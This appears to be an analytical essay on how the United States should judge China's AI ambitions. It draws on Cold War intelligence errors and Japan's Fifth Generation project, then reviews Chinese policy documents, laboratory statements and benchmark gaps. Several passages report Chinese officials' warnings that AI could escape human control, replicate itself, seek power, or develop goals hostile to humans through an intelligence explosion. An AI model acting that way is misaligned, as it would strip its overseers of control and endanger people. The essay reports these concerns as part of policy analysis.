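Soviet intelligence made similar mistakes about the United States. In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, announced a worldwide effort to detect preparations for a nuclear first strike. The effort became known as RYAN, from the Russian words for a nuclear missile attack. Officers in Western capitals received lists of things to watch, including lights in government offices at night, blood donation drives and the movements of senior officials.

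Moscow also had a computer model that compared the two countries' overall strength, according to a 1990 report by the US president's intelligence advisory board, declassified in 2015. The model scored the United States at 100. Soviet officials considered themselves safe at 60 or more and in serious danger at about 40, and by 1984 the Soviet score had fallen to 45. They were treating an unfavourable balance of power as a sign that an attack might be coming. This amounts to using Singer's formula with hostile intent fixed near 1.

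Soviet officials also overestimated some of the capabilities they feared. They believed that the Pershing II missiles NATO was about to station in West Germany could hit Moscow within minutes. The Americans said the missiles' range was too short to reach it.

RYAN was poor at correcting its own errors. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for the British, said his colleagues did not believe an attack was coming. They reported alarming signs anyway because headquarters had asked for them, and the reports then seemed to confirm headquarters' fears.

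In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer, an annual exercise in which its commanders practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. It came weeks after a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, during one of the tensest periods of the late Cold War. The Soviets put some aircraft in East Germany and Poland on higher alert. Leonard Perroots, an American Air Force intelligence officer in Europe, advised against raising the American alert in response. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board concluded in a 1990 report that the United States might unintentionally have put relations with Moscow on a hair trigger.

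Historians disagree about how close the danger was. Those who take it seriously, such as Nate Jones, emphasise Gordievsky's account, the aircraft alerts and the 1990 report's conclusions. Simon Miles and other sceptics have used East European archives to argue that Warsaw Pact officers knew the exercise from earlier years and that RYAN was still being assembled. Many of the relevant Soviet records remain closed. The sceptics seem right that nobody in Moscow was about to launch, but the large effort put into RYAN suggests that Soviet fear of an attack was real. American analysts could have discovered this fear sooner if they had been less inclined to treat Soviet statements about it as propaganda. In May 1984 they still judged that Soviet leaders did not believe war was imminent. By then Reagan, who had learned of Gordievsky's reports from the British, had begun to speak more softly.

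### The German atomic bomb

The fear that Germany would build an atomic bomb rested on better evidence than the fear of a missile gap did. German chemists had discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in December 1938, and the German army had been running a uranium project since 1939. Germany still had Werner Heisenberg, one of the world's best physicists, and it soon controlled uranium from Czechoslovakia and Belgium and the only large heavy-water plant in Europe, in Norway. The Manhattan Project, which some Americans now propose as a model for AI, cost about $2 billion, less than 1 percent of American war spending. Germany might have won the war if it had built the bomb first, so even a small chance of a German bomb was enough to justify the project.

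General Leslie Groves, who directed the Manhattan Project, later wrote that without positive evidence to the contrary he had to assume that Germany's best scientists had the full support of its government and industry. In fact, the German army decided in 1942 that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, and the work continued as a small research effort that never achieved a chain reaction. Germany had the scientists and uranium for a bomb but not the spare industry, and its leaders never decided to build one.

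Groves sent a mission code-named Alsos into Europe behind the advancing armies to find out how close Germany was to a bomb. Its scientific head, the physicist Samuel Goudsmit, reached Strasbourg in November 1944 and read the papers of Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, one of Heisenberg's closest colleagues. The papers showed that Germany had no bomb and was nowhere near building one. In April 1945 the mission found the last German experimental reactor in a cave at Haigerloch. It was too small to sustain a chain reaction.

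British intelligence had reached much the same view by early 1944, based on reports from agents and the absence of any large German plant. Groves did not accept it, and he was probably right to keep building, since a mistake could have been fatal. The Strasbourg papers left much less room for doubt, but the project did not slow down. By then it employed more than 100,000 people, and Roosevelt and Churchill had already discussed using the bomb against Japan, whose own atomic research was tiny. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at Los Alamos, was almost the only scientist to leave, at the end of 1944, after learning that the Germans had given up.

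Whether or not the United States should have bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, a race with Germany could not justify it, because Germany had surrendered three months earlier. Goudsmit recalled telling an American officer it was wonderful that the Germans had no bomb, because the United States would not have to use its own. The officer replied that if the country had such a weapon, it was going to use it.

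## How did the United States react to Japan's Fifth Generation computer project?

In October 1981 Japanese officials and researchers invited foreign scientists to Tokyo and described a computer that would store human knowledge, reason from it and converse with its users in ordinary language. Nobody knew how to build such a computer, whereas engineers did know how to build the kinds of Soviet weapons that Americans overestimated during the Cold War. Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) launched the project the next year. MITI had published its aims, so Americans did not have to guess them, but they did not know whether Japan could achieve them.

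### A machine for drawing conclusions

MITI counted four earlier generations of computers, from vacuum tubes to dense microchips, and called this one the fifth. The project's research centre, the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT), opened in Tokyo in 1982 with a ten-year programme and engineers on loan from Japanese manufacturers. Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, put the investment at ¥54.15 billion (about $417 million) and the staff at around 100 young engineers.

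According to *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* (2022), the project aimed to build large parallel computers for AI using logic programming, particularly the language Prolog. A Prolog programmer writes facts and rules instead of step-by-step instructions. Given the facts that Ann is Ben's parent and Ben is Carl's parent, and the rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent, the computer can work out that Ann is Carl's grandparent. A program that diagnosed diseases might need thousands of rules, and several might apply at each step. An ordinary computer tries them one at a time, but ICOT wanted many processors to try them at once.

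Extra processors help less than one might expect. If three rules apply at every step, a 20-step proof requires searching about 3.5 billion paths. A machine with 1,000 processors can search at most 1,000 times as many paths in the same time, which allows proofs only about six steps longer. To reason much further, the machine needs a good way to ignore most of the paths, which faster hardware does not provide.

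MITI had commercial reasons for taking the risk. Japanese firms had come to dominate the memory chip market, but foreigners accused them of copying American technology. Carl Hewitt, an American critic of logic programming, wrote in *A historical perspective on developing foundations iInfo(TM) information systems* (2009) that MITI wanted to show that Japan could innovate. Logic programming had developed mainly outside the United States, so it seemed like a way to leapfrog the Americans.

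### The alarm in Washington

Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist, had helped invent expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. In 1983 he and the writer Pamela McCorduck published *The Fifth Generation*, which argued that Japan was about to take over AI, another American invention. A 1984 article in the magazine *Creative Computing* compared the Japanese to Henry Ford, saying they meant to mass-produce intelligent machines and also supply the equivalent of roads and petrol stations.

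The fullest account of what followed is *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a history that the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, commissioned and then stopped funding. According to the book, other computer scientists called Feigenbaum "chicken little", but Congress took him seriously. He told a House committee that reasoning machines were inevitable, and he recommended DARPA, which had long funded his research, as one of the institutions that could answer Japan. In April 1983 DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, was asking for $50 million to start a new computing programme. Anthony Battista, a leading staff member of the House Armed Services Committee, thought he should spend substantially more and told him to look at what Japan had done to the American car industry.

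Cooper was less worried about Japan than the people offering him money. Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, had justified the programme in a September 1982 proposal by arguing that the Japanese planned to spend five times as much as the United States on general AI technology, which he called "the last bastion of U.S. leadership in the computer field". But when Cooper and Kahn visited Japan, they concluded that the Japanese were far behind and had chosen the wrong technical path. Cooper later admitted, "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies", and said he had gone to Japan specifically to collect material for that argument.

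Cooper said this after the Japanese project had disappointed, so hindsight may have affected his memory. If he remembered correctly, though, the government already had a sound estimate of Japan's capability in 1983, and the officials who held it had a reason to keep quiet. President Reagan signed the funding into law that December.

### What the Americans and Europeans paid for

DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983), the plan for the new programme, proposed spending $50 million in 1984, $95 million in 1985 and $150 million in 1986, and about $600 million over five years. Its executive summary justified the spending by military needs and recent technical advances, and did not mention Japan. Researchers would improve chips, parallel computers and AI software together, and test the results in three military projects: a self-driving vehicle, an electronic assistant for pilots, and a battle management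 system for commanders of an aircraft carrier group. Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* explains that Cooper named specific applications because that was how to win funding in Washington, while Kahn thought trying to predict them was rather futile.

Companies began to organise before DARPA had a plan. In early 1982 William Norris, chairman of the computer maker Control Data, called a meeting of eighteen industry leaders in Florida. The meeting led to the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), a research consortium that opened in September 1983 with nineteen member companies. The joining fee was $150,000 and later $1 million, and members then funded the research they wanted. For three years, only companies that had paid for a line of research could license its patents.

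American antitrust law made joint research between companies risky, because a company that lost a private suit had to pay three times the damage it had caused. IBM and AT&T stayed out of the research consortium MCC, perhaps because the Justice Department had recently pursued antitrust cases against both. The National Cooperative Research Act of 1984 required courts to weigh the benefits of a joint research venture against its harm to competition, and it limited liability to actual damages for ventures that registered with the government. Roland and Shiman count more than 173 registered consortia by 1991.

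European governments also reacted. Britain sent a delegation to the 1981 Tokyo conference and then set up the Alvey programme. The European Community began ESPRIT, a larger scheme that paid companies and universities in different countries to do research together.

| Programme | Dates | Money | Main goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation (Japan) | 1982–92, plus a final year | About $417 million | Parallel computers that reason by logic |
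| Strategic Computing (US) | 1983–93 | $1.0 billion | Machine intelligence for military use |
| MCC (US companies) | 1983–2000 | About $300 million in the first eight years | Shared research on software, computer design and chip packaging |
| Alvey (Britain) | 1984–90 | About £350 million, more than half of it public | Chips, software and knowledge-based systems |
| ESPRIT, first phase (European Community) | 1984–88 | About 1.5 billion European currency units, half of it public | A competitive European computer industry |

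DARPA thus spent more than twice as much on its answer as Japan spent on the project that had alarmed Congress.

### How the programmes turned out

By 1992 ICOT had built several parallel machines, the largest with hundreds of processors, along with an operating system and programs for tasks such as legal reasoning and proving theorems. *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* describes how the researchers moved during the project from Prolog to a language in which the computer tests a condition attached to each rule, commits to the first rule whose condition is met, and drops the rest. This made parallel programs easier to manage, but ICOT gave up much of the automatic search that had made Prolog attractive for reasoning.

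The hardware also had to compete with ordinary processors, which improved quickly because manufacturers sold them in huge numbers. Suppose a specialised machine is designed to be ten times as fast as an ordinary one and takes four years to build, while ordinary processors double in speed every two years. When the machine is finished, it is only two and a half times as fast, and ordinary processors catch up in less than three more years. According to Hewitt's *Inconsistency Robustness in Logic Programs* (2009), Japanese companies refused to turn ICOT's hardware into products. DARPA made a similar mistake when it bought its researchers specialised computers for the AI language LISP just as the field was moving to general-purpose workstations.

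Not everyone thought the project had failed. Treleaven (1992), in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, called it a major success, mainly for its influence on Japanese software research and on how governments organise joint research. He conceded that some of its forecasts for speech processing had been too ambitious. He defended the choice of logic, arguing that there was no alternative at the time because neural networks, the method behind today's AI, were "a good seven years away". This is a fair defence of the engineers, but it also suggests that in 1982 nobody had a method that could produce the promised machine.

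Strategic Computing did not produce machine intelligence either. Roland and Shiman judge that its greatest disappointments were expert systems and computer vision, which had looked the most promising. DARPA cancelled the self-driving vehicle and the pilot's assistant, although a university successor to the vehicle continued. Speech recognition and planning did better. By 1989 one system could recognise a vocabulary of 1,000 words from any speaker with 94 percent accuracy, in nearly real time. The navy adopted two planning systems, and in 1990 the army used a logistics program called DART to move a corps from Europe to the Persian Gulf. The programme also helped to show that computers with thousands of processors could work, though they were very hard to program. Thinking Machines, the best-known company building them, filed for bankruptcy in 1994. By then DARPA had dropped machine intelligence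 as the goal and turned to fast scientific computing. Strategic Computing ended on 30 June 1993 with almost no public notice and no accounting to Congress.

MCC closed in 2000. Its best-known project, an attempt to write down common sense as rules that a computer could use, became a separate company in the 1990s without achieving anything like human common sense. This was a third large effort that relied on hand-written rules and logic, with much the same result.

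### What the maxim would have advised

Congress treated Japan's announced plan, which was a stated intention, as evidence of what Japan could do. Someone planning against capabilities would have asked what people, machines and methods Japan had. Japan had excellent chip factories but few specialists in AI software. *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* credits the project with training a generation of researchers in fields that Japan had not covered well, so the project began without them. It also began without proof that its method would work on large problems. Planning against capabilities would have meant little concern about Japan's AI and more about its memory chips.

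Memory chips did become a serious problem. Japanese firms drove most American producers out of the market, and American computer makers came to depend on Japanese suppliers. Later in the 1980s, the government and industry jointly funded another consortium, Sematech, to rebuild American chip manufacturing. Congress could have seen this danger from sales figures alone, without knowing anyone's plans for the 1990s.

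Battista had some basis for his prediction, because Japan had already demonstrated the capability to catch up with American industries and then beat them. But Japanese car makers had improved an existing product, while ICOT had to invent a new one. The factories and patient engineers that had helped the car makers were much less useful for invention.

Congress would have needed expert advice to know that the method was weak, and many experts, including Kahn, thought AI was about to advance rapidly. People who believe a technology is ripe tend to overestimate both their own programme and their rival's. But this error was easier to correct than a mistaken count of Soviet missiles, because the evidence was in American laboratories. Logic and hand-written rules had the same difficulties at Stanford as in Tokyo. Frederick Brooks, who had led the software work for IBM's most important mainframe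 computers, and Robert Everett, the president of the research organisation Mitre, told a Pentagon panel that AI was less ripe than DARPA supposed. Their dissent appeared in December 1984, a year after Congress had approved the money.

### Was the alarm useful anyway?

Soon after Strategic Computing began, Carl A. Miller wrote in a paper published by the Nautilus Institute (2012) that the Japanese "may have done a great service" by drawing attention to the need for faster progress in computing. Much supports this view. Strategic Computing cost roughly $100 million a year, less than 0.05 percent of Pentagon spending. Some of the money supported MOSIS, which made experimental chips for university researchers and would have been worth having even without the Fifth Generation project. The 1984 Act would also have been worth having without it, since American companies had other reasons to share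 the cost of research. The American lead over Japan in AI and software engineering grew during the decade, though Roland and Shiman also credit many other programmes and companies.

The argument depends on what else the money could have bought. Bowen, reviewing their book in *Billion-buck voyage into unknown*, points out that Tim Berners-Lee developed the World Wide Web with virtually no financial support while DARPA was spending huge sums on AI. DARPA's managers had left networking out of Strategic Computing until late in the decade. Another review, *ARPA and SCI*, suggests that the time was not ripe for many of the programme's goals, in which case more money would not have helped.

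It is unclear how much of the response Japan caused. Kahn wanted the research because he thought the technology was ready, and Reagan was increasing military spending anyway. Fear of Japan probably made the programme larger and quicker to pass. It also encouraged DARPA to promise machines it could not build, which is a poor way to choose research even when some results are good. The best defence of the spending is that much of it would have been worthwhile without a Japanese threat, and officials could have made that case honestly.

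### How far the comparison with China goes

American companies and agencies that want public money for AI still have a reason to exaggerate a foreign rival's progress, but the Japanese and Chinese cases differ in most other respects. The biggest difference is that Japan announced an ambition far beyond its capability, while China's AI firms are already strong. Anyone who had judged Japan by its capability would have been calmer, but planning against China's capabilities gives more cause for worry than its official plans do.

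The technology has also changed since the Fifth Generation project. At the time, nobody had shown that logical inference on parallel machines could produce general intelligence, and the evidence was discouraging. The method behind current AI, training large neural networks on large amounts of data and compute, has improved steadily for more than a decade. It may still stall before AGI, but sceptics can no longer dismiss a rival merely because of its method.

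Japan was an American ally that invited foreign researchers to take part in the project and reported its progress at international conferences. A Japanese success would have cost American companies sales and perhaps left the Pentagon dependent on foreign parts. Americans who fear a Chinese lead in AGI expect a much larger loss, so they can reasonably take precautions that would have been excessive against Japan.

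## What does China say it wants from advanced AI?

Japan's trade ministry announced in 1981 that it wanted a machine that could reason, so Americans only had to ask whether Japan could build one. The Chinese government has published far more about AI, but it seldom mentions AGI and has set no public date for reaching it. The heads of several Chinese laboratories say openly that they want to build AGI. Researchers at state institutes want it too, though some of them doubt the method that most laboratories use. These groups answer to different bosses and have different reasons to boast or keep quiet, so a quotation from one is poor evidence about the others.

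### The Party and the state

Five official texts and meetings come up in most arguments about Beijing's aims.

| Date | Text or meeting | On general AI | Main emphasis |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | New Generation AI Development Plan | Mentioned, with no target | Making China "the world's primary AI innovation centre" by 2030 |
| April 2023 | Politburo meeting on the economy | Officials should "attach importance to" developing it | Economic recovery |
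| April 2025 | Politburo study session on AI, led by Xi Jinping | Absent from the published summary | Self-reliance and practical uses |
| August 2025 | "AI Plus" opinions | No target | Adoption throughout the economy and government |
| March 2026 | 15th Five-Year Plan | "Explore development paths" for it | AI in every industry, and self-reliance |

At its April 2023 meeting, the Politburo, the two dozen or so officials who lead the Communist Party, gave general AI one clause in a long statement about the economy. The meeting took place about six weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, so the members were probably responding to an American advance. The timing is a small sign that Chinese leaders' interest in AGI depends partly on what American laboratories do.

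Beijing's targets are about adoption. *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), issued by the State Council, China's cabinet, calls for new smart devices and AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, to reach a "penetration rate" above 70 percent by 2027 and above 90 percent by 2030. The document does not define the rate, and local officials could presumably meet the targets by counting phones with a built-in assistant. It also supports research into several kinds of model architecture and breakthroughs in very large computing clusters, which would help with either AGI or cheaper assistants.

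The Five-Year Plan, which covers policy until 2030, mentions AI 52 times, compared with six in the previous plan, according to Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert comments on the plan. He also noted how often the plan uses the word "accelerate". For general AI, it uses the much weaker verb "explore". Johanna Costigan, another contributor, pointed out that the government's annual work report, published the same month, did not mention general AI. She inferred that Beijing considers it worth researching over several years, but not urgent.

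Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an article on 13 September 2026 in a magazine run by China's internet regulator. He called AI "the main arena of global technological competition", as translated by Cowhig in *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (2026). He also repeated Xi's policy from the April 2025 study session of mobilising national resources, relying on Chinese technology and emphasising applications. Bloomberg's report, published in Business Standard as *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026), noted that he saw the dangers mainly in terms of political control and foreign rivalry. He did not mention American laboratory heads' appeals for a slower pace.

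According to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a Reuters story in Prothom Alo, Chen also named two American models, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as possible dangers to China's critical infrastructure. Looking for foreign threats is part of a security minister's job, but if Beijing ever ordered a crash programme, fears like his would be a likely reason.

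Two months later, on 16 November, the Party's theoretical journal *Qiushi* published a warning about an "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves very rapidly. According to the blog post *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), the warning was that such an AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Some Chinese readers take the phrase, *zhineng baofa*, more loosely as a "burst" of intelligence. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called the warning the strongest language on threats to human survival in such an authoritative outlet. Others may treat it as the journal's own view. The article did not recommend slowing down.

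Reuters traced Chinese officials' discussion of the danger to a safety framework from September 2024. Its drafters did not rule out AI that replicates itself, seeks power and competes with humans for control. Xi said in July 2026 that AI should always remain under human control. According to Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026), Beijing accepts that the danger exists but wants to catch up with the United States first.

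These warnings make it harder to argue that Beijing ignores AGI because it doesn't understand it. *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, a post on an online forum, drew that inference because AGI gets less than half a sentence in a 140-page plan. Somebody in the Chinese government has plainly thought about very advanced AI. China's leaders may think it is far off, or they may prefer not to advertise their interest.

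The warnings are much weaker evidence of whether Beijing is racing. A leader who believed in an intelligence explosion would have reason both to fear it and to want to control it first, and the heads of American AI labs have given both reasons for their own work.

### What the Chinese term can mean

The term in these documents is *tongyong rengong zhineng*. *Rengong zhineng* means artificial intelligence, and *tongyong* means general, or in common use for many purposes. *Tongyong* also appears in the Chinese names of General Motors and General Electric. The phrase could therefore mean either "artificial general intelligence" or "general-purpose AI", which can do many different tasks but not necessarily as well as a person.

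Specialists disagree about how to translate one clause in the Five-Year Plan. In the DigiChina collection, Costigan translated it as "general-purpose AI", while Paul Triolo of the Asia Society translated it as "artificial general intelligence". Commenters on the forum post had the same argument about the 2017 plan. One cited an article in favor of "general-purpose" there, and the post's author replied that a Five-Year Plan matters more anyway, because provincial leaders' promotions usually depend on its priorities.

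Local officials have used the term *tongyong rengong zhineng* (general artificial intelligence) very loosely. In May 2023 the city of Beijing issued measures to promote it that covered computing power, training data and large models, with trials in medicine, finance, driving and government services. None of these requires human-level AI, and ChatGPT would already have counted as general artificial intelligence in this sense.

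The looser meaning probably also fits the Politburo's 2023 statement, since large language models were the big news that spring. It fits the 2026 plan less well. By then Chinese firms were selling general-purpose models to millions of people, and a government has little need to explore paths to something its companies already sell. The plan's drafters probably meant something more advanced, though they may not have agreed on what.

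### The laboratories

The laboratories' meaning is clearer, partly because their staff often write the English letters "AGI". DeepSeek has used the slogan "Unravel the mystery of AGI with curiosity". Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that AGI might arrive in two, five or ten years but would come within his lifetime. He also thought that Chinese AI could not keep following others forever. Companies often talk about AGI to attract investors, but DeepSeek was then funded by Liang's own hedge fund, which makes his statement more credible than most.

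Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, told the company's cloud conference in September 2025 that AGI was a certainty and only the starting point for a superintelligence that would improve itself. Alibaba had already promised to spend 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. But Alibaba rents out computing power, so Wu would gain from persuading customers that they will soon need much more of it.

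Tang Jie, a founder of Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), has given the most concrete account. *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* (Li, 2026) reports that Tang sees recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve the process that produces AI systems, as a critical path to AGI and a source of new risks for human oversight. In September 2026 he claimed that his company already had the smallest version of recursive self-improvement.

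The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *唐杰发文：智谱实现了RSI的最小循环* (2026) that Z.ai wanted to run one of its models for users on a cluster of more than 100,000 Chinese-made AI chips, whose software was immature and poorly documented. AI agents based on Z.ai's own models rewrote much of the system that served the model, and in two weeks it could handle about three times as much work as before.

The agents could write code, but they often got stuck because they didn't know why performance had fallen. From a 20 percent drop, they could tell that something was wrong but not where. Z.ai's engineers gave them quick, lightweight checks that showed whether a calculation was correct, where the time was going and which option was faster under which conditions. With these, an agent traced one delay across two programming languages and found a lock that the software never released. Fixing it cut the time lost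 to moving data from more than 30 percent to less than 1 percent.

Tang said that Z.ai was still far from recursive self-improvement, and his account supports that. People set the goals, built the checks and reviewed every risky change. The agents made a model more efficient to run rather than more intelligent, and a threefold gain is easier to get on unfamiliar chips with bad software than on a system that engineers have tuned for years. But greater efficiency leaves more compute for research, and Z.ai wants its current models to build the environments in which its next models train.

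CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve* reports that Z.ai will put about 60 percent of the net proceeds of a $5 billion fundraising round, or roughly $3 billion, into its next models and a "fully self-training system". Investors can hold a company to a spending commitment like this more easily than to a speech.

A laboratory can want AGI and still be happy to follow quickly and reach it second. Yao Shunyu, a senior researcher at Tencent who used to work at OpenAI, described this kind of caution at a Beijing conference in January 2026. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026), a translation of the discussion, quotes him as saying that Chinese researchers prefer safer problems. They are confident they can reproduce a proven method within months, he says, but few will bet on one that may not work at all. He wanted this to change.

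Jacquesthibs thinks Chinese companies have come to believe in AGI but not in superintelligence. Wu's speech is an exception, though it may also be a sales pitch. If Jacquesthibs is right, most of these companies have less reason to fear coming second.

### The state institutes

Companies and the state overlap more than these three headings suggest. On 17 September 2026, researchers from the private company ByteDance, the state-run Tsinghua University, the government-backed Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and other institutions published a five-stage road map for recursive self-improvement. In the first stage, an AI carries out improvements that engineers have designed. Later it chooses its own upgrades and decides what it needs to learn, and in the last stage it keeps refining the methods of improvement. The researchers gave no timetable, and they expected progress to be much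 easier in software than in robotics.

Other state researchers expect AGI to come from robotics and similar work, an approach called embodied AI because the system learns by acting in the physical world instead of mainly from text. An essay in American Affairs describes its Chinese supporters as doubting that ever larger language models will lead to AGI, and as preferring to build robots and self-driving cars that improve through their own experience.

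Wuhan has been the best-known testing ground. In *Wuhan's AI Development* (January 2025), William Hannas, Huey-Meei Chang and Daniel Chou of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reported that institutes linked to the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Peking University were working with Huawei and the local government to put AI into factories, commerce and city administration. The systems would collect data as people used them and become more capable, which might eventually lead to AGI. Hannas, Chang and Chou treated this as an alternative to the route American companies were following, and one that would also help the state supervise its citizens.

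If the Wuhan researchers are right, Americans are slightly wrong to ask whether China is pursuing diffusion or AGI, because an official who put AI into every factory would be pursuing both. A survey of his budget could not separate the two. The Five-Year Plan offers some support for this reading, because the same sentence encourages embodied AI and mentions paths to general AI.

However, nobody has yet shown that data from factories and city offices produces general intelligence. The most capable Chinese models, like the most capable American ones, still come from companies that train large language models. Researchers at an institute that depends on public money also have an obvious reason to tell officials that the AI adoption those officials already want will lead to AGI. The Wuhan work is better evidence of what some state scientists hope for than of what the leadership has decided.

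### Three readings

Kyle Chan (2026) gave Congress the clearest version of the view that Beijing puts applications first. In his April testimony, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, he said the goal of Chinese policymakers is "not to achieve AGI" but to use AI as a powerful general-purpose technology. Sheehan has also stressed the official focus on practical uses. The essay in American Affairs describes the comparison of AI with electricity as perhaps the most influential view in China, in both policy and practice. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* extends the argument to Chinese companies, which are rushing to build world-class models but, in its account, are "playing a different game" from Americans who are obsessed with AGI.

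Analysts at the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research organisation that follows Chinese official writing, think instead that AGI is quietly central to China's AI goals. Supporters of this view can point to state institutes whose stated purpose is AGI, such as the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, to the large computing clusters in official plans, and to the return of the term in a document as important as the Five-Year Plan. They also make a fair point that a government can hold an aim without constantly talking about it.

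These readings conflict less than they appear to, because their supporters are partly describing different people. Chan's testimony about policymakers could be accurate even if Liang and Tang are doing all they can to build AGI. His critics need to show that the government has adopted the laboratories' aim or would pay for it. Ben Murphy of the Georgetown centre noted in the DigiChina collection that the new plan would give leading companies more say in national technology decisions and more freedom to choose their technical routes. If Beijing funds companies and lets them choose, it could end up funding a race to AGI without any official having ordered one.

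In *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, Jacob Stokes examines four interpretations of China's approach and concludes that it is best understood as a "messy and still-developing mix" of all four. AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities, but it is not yet the guiding aim that it is in Silicon Valley and may never become one.

Stokes is probably closest to the truth, given how differently ministers, founders and state scientists talk. But a mixed account can fit almost any new fact. An official who accepts it still has to decide how likely the state is to commit itself to a race, and the quotations above do little to settle that.

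### How little a statement proves

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 40 percent chance that China is quietly racing to AGI. Then a minister gives a speech about AI in factories and hospitals. The analyst estimates a 70 percent chance of such a speech if China is racing, since it would want those applications too and have reason to hide its pursuit of AGI, and a 90 percent chance if it is not.

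In an invented example, 40 of 100 possible Chinese governments are racing, and 28 of those 40 stress applications in their speeches. Of the 60 that are not racing, 54 also stress applications. Racing governments therefore give 28 of the 82 speeches that stress applications, so hearing such a speech lowers the chance that China is racing from 40 percent to about 34 percent. The drop will be similarly small whenever both kinds of government would say much the same thing.

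The analyst would learn almost nothing from more speeches of the same kind, because Chinese officials repeat approved wording, as Chen repeated Xi's. She would learn much more if the leadership stopped stressing applications and talked about AGI instead. She would then use the remaining probabilities, 0.3 and 0.1, and her estimate would rise to 67 percent.

A comparison with the United States is a rough check on this reasoning. Chorzempa found striking similarities between the Chinese plan and the American AI Action Plan of 2025, since both were meant to speed up AI development and widen its use. A Chinese analyst who read only the American plan could easily have concluded that the United States put applications first, and missed most of what OpenAI and Anthropic were doing.

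The analyst could learn more from how Beijing uses scarce resources than from the speech, because a racing government cannot easily use the same chips for two purposes. Suppose she looks for a large cluster that the state has reserved for one laboratory's training run and that serves no customers. She thinks she would find one with probability 0.5 if China were racing and 0.05 if it were not. Finding one would raise her estimate that China is racing from 40 percent to 87 percent. Finding none would lower it to 26 percent, a bigger fall than the speech produced. But if the government could hide half of these clusters, finding none would lower it only to 34 percent, which is no more reassuring than the speech.

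How China allocates computing power can reveal its priorities because it does not have enough for every aim. Officials have to decide, for example, whether a laboratory's experiment or a bank's customer service comes first. The Five-Year Plan provides for a national network that pools computing power and sends work to underused data centres. If officials began to give one laboratory priority on that network for months at a time, outsiders would learn more about China's aims than they would from another line about AGI in a plan.

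State spending is the next best clue to China's aims. Charles Sun of Yale, also writing for DigiChina, described state support for AI in early 2026. Energy subsidies had reportedly halved the power bills of some data centres that used Chinese AI chips, and the finance ministry had proposed a 20 percent price advantage for domestic products in government purchasing. By his account, the state was not telling companies to build particular models. These measures fit a government that cares most about self-reliance and adoption, but a government that planned to race later would also sensibly start with self-reliance in chips. A state grant for a very large training run with no commercial use would be much stronger evidence of an intention to race.

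The targets Beijing gives local officials also matter, because the officials' careers depend on them. So far, the published targets measure how many people and firms use AI. A mayor whose promotion depends on a 70 percent adoption rate has little reason to spend his budget on AGI, even if the Five-Year Plan encourages him to explore it.

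## What could China do in AI if it chose to race?

A planner who took the maxim literally would assess China's capabilities and ignore Beijing's plans and speeches. In 2026 the best Chinese models were about half a year behind the best American ones, but American laboratories had roughly sixteen times as much compute.

### The gap in months

Analysts usually measure the gap by how long ago an American model first scored as well as the best Chinese model does now. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one index and finds that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average since 2023. The gap has ranged from four to fourteen months.

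The US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), applied a similar method to DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. CAISI (2026) used the pattern of right and wrong answers to estimate an ability score for each model and a difficulty for each question. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored about 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about 1,260. With a gap that large, if GPT-5.5 has an 80 percent chance of solving a task, DeepSeek V4 Pro has a little over a 20 percent chance. DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

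DeepSeek's own results put its model only about two months behind, mainly because it chose different tests from CAISI's. On three sets of competition mathematics, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 96 or 97 percent, close to GPT-5.5. On a private test of translating programs between programming languages, it scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. CAISI chose its tests before seeing any results and included non-public questions, so its figure is probably better.

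In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model beat the top American models at building the visible parts of websites. A week later, CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, released *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which was much less favorable. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5.

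The choice of index matters as much as the choice of test. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the newsletter writer scaling01 (2026) placed Kimi K3 on two indices, one from Epoch and one from the company Artificial Analysis. The Artificial Analysis index gives more than half its weight to AI agents and short coding problems, at which Chinese models are strong. Clark (2026) reported a British estimate for cyber tasks in *Import AI 465*.

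| Measure | Date | How far Chinese models trail |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, five fields, DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | About 8 months |
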